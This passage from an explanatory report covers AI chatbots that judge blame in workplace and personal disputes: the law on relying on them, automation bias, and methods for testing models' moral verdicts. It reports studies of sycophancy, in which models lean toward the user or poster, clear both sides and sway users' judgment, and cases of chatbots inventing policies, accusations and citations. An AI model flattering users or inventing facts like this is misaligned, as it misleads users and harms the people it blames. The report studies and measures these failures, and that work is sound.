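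Priya may still use a chatbot, because people may represent themselves, but the restriction matters to whoever supplies the advice. A friend who drafts her claim with ChatGPT and charges her for it could be breaking the rules. How the rules apply to the company behind the chatbot is less settled. Regulators can also use consumer protection law. In February 2025, the Federal Trade Commission finalised an order requiring DoNotPay to pay $193,000 after it advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its work matched a human lawyer's.

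### Managers and personnel investigators

A manager's decision has fewer safeguards than a court's. Often nobody represents the worker, and the manager reading the model's answer may have set the targets that contributed to the accident. A manager who asks "Does this justify dismissing the driver?" has already excluded himself from the people who might be to blame.

California has passed what it describes as the first US law of its kind on this. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) announced on 30 September that employers may no longer rely only on AI when they discipline or dismiss someone. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, describe how the bill, SB 947, treats an employer that relies primarily on an automated system:

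- A human has to corroborate the output.
- The employer has to notify the worker about the use of the system when announcing the decision.
- If the worker asks, the employer has to describe the worker's data that it used.

A manager who finds the model's paragraph about Lee convincing has not corroborated it, because being convinced adds no evidence. Corroboration should mean finding evidence that the model's answer did not depend on, such as the service log or an account from the colleague who called Lee away. The notice is also of limited use because it comes with the decision. Lee needs to hear the accusation while his reply can still change the outcome.

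The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes some uses of AI as high-risk. The list in Annex III includes systems intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case, as well as similar uses in alternative dispute resolution. It also covers systems intended for decisions about promotion or dismissal, or for monitoring and evaluating workers. The Act exempts some narrow procedural and preparatory tasks, so a tool that only sorts case files might not count as high-risk.

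Those rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that it postponed the main obligations for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. These obligations include keeping logs and designing the system so that a person can oversee it. The Act mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Employers will also have to tell workers before using a high-risk system on them.

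The categories depend on a system's intended use. They clearly cover software sold for deciding disciplinary cases, but it is less obvious how they apply when a manager pastes a complaint into a general chatbot.

Until then, the General Data Protection Regulation gives European workers some protection. It restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Where it allows such decisions, it generally gives people a right to human intervention and to contest the result. In *SCHUFA*, a December 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, an employer might not escape the rule by having a manager sign whatever the system recommends.

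### When the answer accuses someone falsely

Suppose Lee checked the brakes, but the chatbot tells the manager that he did not. Lee's position depends on who repeated the claim and what they did with it.

Companies usually can't avoid liability by blaming their chatbot. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable after the airline's chatbot invented a refund policy for bereaved passengers. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission," according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026). But the case concerned a customer who relied on false information, and a person whom a chatbot accuses has to prove different things.

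*Walters v. OpenAI*, decided by a Georgia court in May 2025, shows how difficult it can be to hold an AI company liable for a false accusation. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, faced allegations of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI because the journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and soon established that the story was untrue, and because Walters had not shown negligence or recoverable damages.

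A manager who copies the accusation into a dismissal letter is in a weaker position than OpenAI was. The letter has no warning that its contents may be invented, its readers have reason to take it as a finding, and Lee loses his wages. The employer is also now making the claim itself. Checking the log first would protect both Lee and the employer.

### Whether human review catches the mistakes

Nearly all these rules rely on a person to catch the model's errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested how well people do this in a simulated flight task in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Participants with a highly reliable but imperfect computer aid missed events that it failed to flag, and they followed its wrong advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it. Participants without the aid did better on the monitoring task.

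Judges don't always follow a machine's advice, though. *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) analyses an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which judges saw a risk score before deciding on bail in a random selection of cases. Providing the scores had little overall effect on the decisions, which is some reassurance that judges don't defer to them blindly.

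A fluent paragraph about who was to blame is probably more persuasive than a number, but neither experiment tested one. The quarrels that Cheng and colleagues studied are closer to this case, and knowing that the adviser was an AI did little to protect people from its influence. But those people were judging their own conduct, while an investigator has less at stake and more time to check the advice.

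Experience with AI may not make reviewers more careful. The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reports that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it significantly more than those who don't. Regular users may have learned that it deserves trust, or people who already trusted it may have been more willing to use it. A survey of trust can't show which group catches more errors.

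Investigators who start from the model's answer will tend to look for evidence that supports it, so it can help to read the log, interview Lee and write down a provisional view first. They then have something to compare the answer with. An employer can also record how often reviewers overrule the system. If reviewers have never overruled it in 200 cases, the employer should slip in a few answers with known errors and see whether anyone notices.

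### Consistency and the shared error

The best argument for using AI here is that human decisions vary widely. In the May 2026 trial over the Houston explosion, the jury blamed the factory alone. Another jury assigned 3M and the factory 49% of the fault each, according to a press release from the residents' lawyers on EZ Newswire. The trials had different plaintiffs and evidence, so the gap isn't purely arbitrary, but few people would be comfortable if an award depended on which jury they happened to get. A model that applies one method to every case could narrow such gaps, and experiments by Posner and his collaborators suggest it would be less influenced by a sympathetic defendant.

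Another argument for AI-assisted decisions is that they are cheap. Many people with a small claim get no hearing because a lawyer would cost more than they could win. Without an AI-assisted decision, their realistic option may be to give up.

However, a shared model repeats its mistakes wherever it is used. A judge who is too harsh on drivers affects the drivers in one court, while a model with the same tendency affects every driver whose employer uses it. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (de Martim, 2026) lists incidents in the US, the UK, Canada and Brazil in which plausible but invented citations reached legal proceedings. De Martim argues that connecting models to legal databases has reduced outright invention, but that they now tend to cite real documents that are out of date or taken out of context. Readers are less likely to notice an outdated rule than a case that doesn't exist.

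Shared errors also weaken appeals. Suppose an investigator and an appeal manager each miss a given kind of mistake 20% of the time. If their misses are independent, both miss it in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases. If both rely on the same model and miss the mistake only when the model does, the figure stays at 20%, and the appeal catches none of the mistakes the investigator missed. The risk is highest when the two sides' lawyers also use that model, because nobody in the process then has an independent reason to object.

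Consistency is also less valuable if the model learned from biased decisions. A system trained on past awards will tend to repeat past arbitrators' mistakes. It may also treat two cases alike because the fact that distinguishes them is missing from the file.

People can look for a shared error more systematically than for scattered human ones. In an afternoon, a developer can have a model decide the same case a thousand times with the names changed, which nobody can ask of a judge. The argument for consistency is therefore strongest where somebody has run such tests, the parties can correct the facts before the decision, and the appeal goes to a person who does not consult the same model.

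## Testing a model that gives such advice

Having a model decide the same case a thousand times shows how often its verdict changes, but not whether the verdict is right. To check that, a developer has to compare the verdict with something outside the model, usually crowd votes, expert ratings, court decisions or the output of a formal causal model.

### What counts as a right answer

| Standard | What agreement with it can show | What it cannot show |
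|---|---|---|
| Crowd verdicts | The model shares a community's everyday norms | That the community was right, or heard the whole story |
| Expert ratings | The model weighs intentions, duties and excuses much as those experts do | That other experts would agree |
| Decided cases | The model reaches the result a court reached after hearing both sides | Who deserved moral blame, or what a court elsewhere would decide |
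| Formal causal models | The model applies a causal test correctly | That the equations fit the facts, or that anyone deserves blame |

A developer testing a whole answer to Dana needs more than one of these. In version B, the but-for test has a definite result, and a model that calls Dana's speed a but-for cause is wrong no matter how many people agree with it. But no equation can settle whether Dana owes Priya an apology. A crowd's opinion is at least relevant to that question, because whether an apology is owed depends partly on what people expect of each other.

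The standards also leave out some of the hardest cases. SAB-Bench dropped the questions its two experts disagreed on, and court records omit disputes that settled.

A model can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) argues that matching human verdicts is not enough to show moral competence. One alternative is to score answers with a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should cover. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses rubrics to assess a model's reasoning as well as its conclusion. A rubric for Dana's case might give a point for asking whether anyone had set Dana's pace. A low score is ambiguous, because a model may omit points from a short reply that it would have listed if asked for every consideration.

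*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) criticises tests that rely on prepackaged scenarios. The writer of such a scenario has already picked out the facts that matter, but a user may leave some out, as Dana did by not mentioning Omar in the first message. A realistic test should therefore include incomplete accounts and give credit for asking about what is missing.

### What comparisons with Reddit have found

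Most large comparisons use crowd verdicts. *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) tested seven models on 10,826 disputes from r/AmITheAsshole. The models could blame the poster, the other person, both or neither, or ask for more information. Each model judged every dispute three times, except GPT-4, which judged each one twice. The last column shows how well a model's own runs agreed, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

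| | Poster at fault | Other person at fault | Agreement with itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 17.0% | 76.4% | – |
| GPT-4 | 12.7% | 75.0% | 0.85 |
| Claude Haiku | 8.3% | 86.9% | 0.89 |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 7.3% | 88.1% | 0.65 |
| GPT-3.5 | 31.3% | 55.3% | 0.60 |
| Gemma 7B | 14.7% | 60.8% | 0.41 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.2% | 7.6% | 0.71 |
| Llama 2 7B | 79.2% | 1.0% | 0.37 |

Developers have long since replaced all seven models, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. Raw agreement is also a poor score, because a program that always blamed the other person would match Reddit 76.4% of the time. Alpha corrects for this, and GPT-4, the model closest to Reddit, had an alpha of only 0.34.

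In one dispute, an 18-year-old with social anxiety asked her sibling to buy her emergency contraception, and the sibling refused so that she would learn to talk to strangers. The top Reddit comment blamed the sibling because of what was at stake. Most of the models treated the dispute as a general question about support and facing fears, and they gave four different verdicts among them.

Newer models seem to favour the poster. In *Human-AI Moral Judgment Congruence on Real-World Scenarios*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2025) tested five models on 847 posts that remained after they removed contested ones. By majority verdict, excluding ties, the models cleared 155 of the 431 posters whom readers had blamed (36.0%), but blamed only 38 of the 382 whom readers had cleared (9.9%).

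McNemar's test checks whether two kinds of disagreement are equally common. If the models had leaned neither way, their 193 disagreements with readers would have split roughly evenly, but they split 155 to 38, which is far too uneven to be chance. Leniency varied by model. OpenAI's o4-mini agreed with readers on 50.9% of the posts where readers blamed the poster and 89.3% of the others. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 73.8% and 74.8%, so it was barely lenient.

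When Li and colleagues used DeepSeek R1 to translate the posts into Chinese, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3 excused many posters they had blamed in English, while Claude 4.0 Sonnet's verdicts were stable. Translation errors could have caused some of the changes.

A follow-up paper, *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026), tested 13 models on the same posts. Twelve blamed the poster less often than readers did, and the models' average was 39.6%, compared with 53.6% for readers. For nine models, the study varied the language of the story separately from the language in which the model wrote out its reasoning. Changing the reasoning language moved the share of posters blamed by an average of 7.2 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for changing the story's language. The pattern held when the translations came from Google Translate.

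In one story, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents in English but supported them in Chinese. A developer who tests only in English would miss this difference. Reddit's readers are also a narrow group to compare a model against, since Li and colleagues cite an estimate that 48% of the site's traffic comes from the United States.

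### Scoring against the full spread of answers

A majority verdict doesn't show whether the vote was close, and the tests on causal stories had the same problem. Li and colleagues avoided it by removing contested posts, but that leaves only the disputes in which people least need advice.

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, kept every vote. They collected 51,776 judgments on 1,618 disputes and put each dispute to a model as many times as people had judged it. The score for a dispute is:

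gap = | share of people who find the conduct acceptable − share of the model's answers that do |

Suppose 45 of 100 readers find Dana's conduct acceptable, and a model condemns it in all 100 runs. The model agrees with the majority, but the gap between its rate of acceptance and the readers' is 0.45. If only 5 readers had found the conduct acceptable, the gap would be 0.05.

Russo and colleagues found an average gap of 0.25 for GPT models and 0.28 for Claude models. Pooling all the models' answers reduced the gap to 0.22. In the most evenly divided disputes, the gap for GPT models rose to about 0.34 because they usually settled on one verdict, most often "acceptable". *Who Gets the Kidney? (2025)* similarly warns that models can look aligned with people in clear cases but diverge sharply in contested ones.

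The models also gave a narrower range of reasons than people did. The models' ten most common values, led by autonomy and care, made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common values. All these models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

It doesn't make sense to aim for a low gap in the advice itself. If a model matched the crowd by condemning Dana on 55 days out of 100, the advice would depend on which day Dana asked. It would be better to ask the model what share of people would blame Dana, compare that estimate with the votes, and check whether its reply mentions serious disagreement. Some disagreement also deserves no weight. A good model would not blame a woman for provoking the partner who hit her, even if a third of a crowd did.

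### Testing stability without a right answer

Stability tests don't require choosing a standard to judge verdicts against. If an edit to a case adds no relevant fact but the verdict changes, something other than the facts has influenced it. The flip rate is the share of cases in which this happens.

The most thorough study of this is *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026). The study took 2,939 Reddit disputes from early 2025 and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write 11 altered versions of each. Three versions had surface edits, such as a different time of day or an extra sentence about the weather. Two changed the narrator's voice, one to first person without Reddit slang and the other to third person ("the main person"). Six added a persuasive line, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". Four models then gave 129,156 judgments.

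The noise floor is the rate at which verdicts change by chance even when the text doesn't. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured it by running each original dispute three times and counting the disputes that didn't get the same verdict every time. The table gives percentages.

| Model | Surface edits | Narrator's voice | Persuasive line | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 12.1 | 3.9 |
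| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1 | 22.8 | 10.7 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2 | 27.0 | 10.6 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6 | 30.2 | 10.0 | 9.8 |
| All four | 7.5 | 24.3 | 10.8 | 8.3 |

On average, surface edits changed no more verdicts than the noise floor, while changing the voice changed about three times as many. But this comparison understates the effect of surface edits, because the noise floor counts cases where three original runs fail to agree, while a flip requires only that one new run differ from their most common verdict. A model that departs from its usual verdict in 5% of runs would have a noise floor of about 14%, but a flip rate of only about 5% if the edits had no effect. For GPT-4.1, surface edits changed more verdicts than even the noise floor.

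Some of the 24.3% may also come from the question rather than the voice, because the models received a differently worded question and different answer labels for each voice. Two reviewers checked 100 altered disputes and agreed that every one kept its central conflict, but one noticed unintended changes in 19 and the other in 8.

The persuasive lines did not always work as intended. In one dispute, a man questioned his girlfriend's choice to drink tea with caffeine, which made her anxious. Three of the four models at first blamed nobody. When he added "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models switched to blaming him. Across all the disputes, such self-justification raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points. Saying that other people had criticised him raised it by 4.3 percentage points, which may be reasonable, since other people's opinions are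 some evidence.

The paper gives two different flip rates for "no one at fault", 54.0% in one place and 30.2% in another, but ranks it as the least stable verdict both times. More than half of flips (58.0%) changed whether the narrator was to blame.

### How the format changes the verdict

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva then varied the format of the request, using 1,200 of the original and altered texts. The standard format asked for a verdict followed by an explanation. One alternative asked for the explanation first, and another moved the instructions into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. These two structured formats produced the same verdict only 67.6% of the time. When the researchers added a third format, which gave the model the dispute without instructions, all three produced the same verdict 35.7% of the time.

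Without instructions, the models mostly offered support and practical advice. They blamed the narrator in 9.2% of replies, compared with 38.2% in the standard format. A language model sorted these free-form replies into verdicts. It agreed with two human reviewers only 48% and 56% of the time, while the reviewers agreed with each other 68% of the time. Agreement was much higher on the simpler question of whether a reply blamed the narrator, so the drop in blame is more reliable than the exact flip rates.

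The paper concludes that format matters more than any change to the story, but its sampling makes this less certain. The smaller sample of 1,200 texts contained equal numbers of four verdicts. In the full set, over half the verdicts blamed the other person, and that verdict was by far the most stable. The smaller sample therefore had a larger share of verdicts that flip easily, which would raise its flip rates regardless of format.

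Four models that reason at length before answering, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, still changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the format changed. Verdicts were less stable in disputes where the models rechecked their conclusions, probably because those disputes were harder.

### A test procedure

All four main models in that study are now well behind the leading ones. Their flip rates don't transfer to a new model, but the method does. A developer could run it in eight steps:

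1. Collect disputes that the model is unlikely to have seen, and write matched versions that differ in one detail. Have people check that nothing else changed.
2. Run the original version several times to find the noise floor.
3. Swap the perspective, so that the other party is the user or narrator.
4. Change the outcome and keep the conduct the same.
5. Swap the names, and change the sex of each party separately.
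6. Add an excuse or another fact that should matter.
7. Ask for free-form replies as well as forced choices, through the product that people really use.
8. Compare the flips with the noise floor and count which way they go.

The first step matters because models train on a lot of text from Reddit. Russo and colleagues rewrote their posts and kept only the 7.2% that GPT-4o-mini never recognised as coming from the forum. The seventh step matters because Klem and Peters found that a model can behave differently on its public website than through the API.

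For every edit, the developer should write down in advance what ought to change. In the warehouse, that might look like this:

| Edit | What should change | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Priya is the user instead of Dana | The tone and the questions | Who was at fault, and how far |
| Priya stops to answer her phone and nobody is hurt | Whether there is an injury to answer for | How careless Dana's driving was |
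| Priya becomes a man | Nothing | Every finding |
| Lee had left for an urgent safety repair and reported the missed check | Lee's blame falls | Whether the worn brakes contributed |
| Omar had punished drivers who refused to speed | Dana's blame falls and Omar's rises | Whether the speed contributed |
| Version A becomes version B | The but-for findings on Lee and Dana | How much blame each deserves |

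One way to score the first row is to use the perspective range from the earlier experiments on "Me". Another is to count the disputes in which a model clears both sides of blame. Klem and Peters call this the clearest sign of excessive accommodation, because the model must contradict itself to clear both.

It also helps to check that a test can detect a model known to be biased. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) ran 1,591 pairs of opposing accounts through a model with different instructions. The model cleared both sides in 24.6% of pairs with its baseline instructions, 62.7% with instructions that made it strongly sycophantic, and 19.4% with instructions that made it objective. The test evidently responds to sycophancy, but differences between the two accounts may explain some of the remaining 19.4%.

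### A worked example

Suppose a developer tests a model on 100 disputes. The model judges each dispute twice in the same form, then a third time with the other party labeled as the user. Eight verdicts flip on repetition and 24 flip after the swap, so the flip rate is 24 − 8 = 16 percentage points higher with the swap.

Before counting how often the model's verdict flips, the developer has to replace "you" and "the other person" with names. If the model blames "you" when Dana is the user and "the other person" when Priya is the user, it has blamed Dana both times, so the verdict hasn't flipped.

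The uncertainty depends on how far the two sets of flips overlap. Suppose 4 disputes flipped both times. Then *b* = 20 flipped only under the swap and *c* = 4 only on repetition. With *n* = 100 disputes:

standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n* = √(24 − 2.56) / 100 ≈ 0.046

The excess is 16 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 25 (1.96 standard errors each way). The swap almost certainly has some effect. If it had none, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 4 would turn up about once in 650 such tests. But this test can't distinguish a true excess of 7 points, which would be a modest flaw, from one of 25, which would be serious. Using 400 disputes would halve the width of the range. Running each version several times would also help, because a single repetition gives only a rough estimate of the noise floor.

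The direction of the flips shows what kind of problem the model has. If 21 of the 24 moved blame away from the new user and 3 moved it towards them, the model favours its user. If they split 12 to 12, the labels change the verdict without consistently favouring either side, and an instruction against sycophancy probably wouldn't fix that.

### When the flip rate hides a bias

Verdict flips that mostly go in one direction can reveal a bias even when they are no more frequent than noise would produce. In *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution*, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 11,270 Reddit disputes in four versions, one for each combination of male or female poster and male or female second party. Changing one person's sex flipped between 5.2% and 19.1% of verdicts, depending on the model.

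GPT-5 mini's flip rate was 10.7%. Repeating the same question would produce about as many flips, since in a check of 150 disputes its verdicts matched its most common answer only 90 to 93% of the time. But 73% of its flips favoured women, whereas random flips would have split about evenly.

The other party's sex affected the models' verdicts on the poster more than the poster's own sex did. Making the poster a woman cut by 9 to 52% the odds that a model would blame the poster, while making the other party a woman multiplied those odds by 2.7 to 9.2. In one dispute, a man refused to move near his partner's university because he doubted that the degree would justify the rent and debt. Three of the four models cleared him when the partner was a man and blamed him when the partner was a woman.

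A test that changed only the user's sex would have missed most of this bias. Changing one partner's sex also changes whether a couple is same-sex, which could itself affect the verdict. But the effect of the other party's sex remained in all four models when Sharma and colleagues looked only at 6,855 non-romantic disputes. The four models were small or are now old, so the size of the bias in current systems is unknown.

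### Stable models can still be wrong

A model's verdicts can be stable and still be wrong. A model that blamed the driver in every accident would pass every stability test, because it would give the same verdict no matter who told the story, what the people were called or how often the developer asked. But it would also blame drivers who had done nothing wrong. In Sachdeva and van Nuenen's study, Claude Haiku had the most stable verdicts of the seven models, yet it blamed posters half as often as Reddit users did.

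Developers therefore need to measure two kinds of error:

false changes = share of irrelevant edits after which the verdict changes

missed changes = share of relevant edits after which the verdict stays the same

A model that always blames the driver never changes its verdict when it shouldn't, but it also fails to change it when an edit to the case gives the driver a complete excuse. A small excuse may justify less blame without reversing the verdict, so a scale is better than a yes-or-no answer for this part of the test.

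A model that gets the original case right may still respond badly when the details change. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 models dilemmas about whether to break a moral rule. They then spelled out the benefits of breaking it, described someone's suffering more vividly, or replaced a stranger with someone close. Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points.

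They compared the models with 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas. People's judgments shifted most when the case involved someone close to them, while most models' judgments shifted most when the text described the benefits. GPT-4o-mini agreed with people on 65% of the original dilemmas, and OpenHermes-2.5, an older and smaller model, agreed on 35%. Yet OpenHermes-2.5's shifts matched people's more closely for two of the three kinds of change. These comparisons are rough because they rest on few dilemmas.

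When an edit to a case shifts people's judgments, it isn't always right for the AI to copy that shift. A vivid description of Priya's pain is a good reason for sympathy, but it isn't evidence of how fast Dana drove. For the relevant edits, the developer has to decide what should happen to the AI's answer and defend that decision, which again requires choosing a standard. The formal model can supply the answer for the change from version A to version B. For Lee's urgent repair, the developer might ask several experts and keep the range of their answers.

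### Scoring replies and their effects on users

Forced choices are easy to count, but Dana would receive a paragraph, which needs at least two measures, one for whom it blames and one for how it treats her. Pulipaka and colleagues had a model write replies designed to score as low as possible on the three measures that *ELEPHANT* applies to single replies. The replies passed, but most of them failed a separate check on whether they suitably acknowledged the user's feelings. Training a model only to lower those scores could therefore make its replies cold.

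Even a good paragraph of advice may have a bad effect, so the last part of the test needs human participants. Satisfaction ratings are inadequate because participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues preferred and trusted the model that distorted their judgment. Better measures are how sure people are that they were in the right, whether they can describe the other person's point of view, and whether they intend to make amends.

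The comparison group also matters. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared a model that agreed with users to a neutral one that presented several perspectives, and two of its studies added a model that challenged users. This design can separate the effect of agreement from the effect of criticism. A developer could randomly assign people with a real dispute to the model under test, a neutral model or no AI.

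Making people less sure of themselves is not always an improvement. If Lee had a good reason to skip the check and blames himself for everything, good advice should leave him feeling less guilty. The researchers therefore need some evidence of who was at fault, which they could perhaps get by recruiting both parties to a dispute and hearing each account separately. A few weeks later, they could ask both whether anyone had apologised, since people don't always do what they told a researcher they would.
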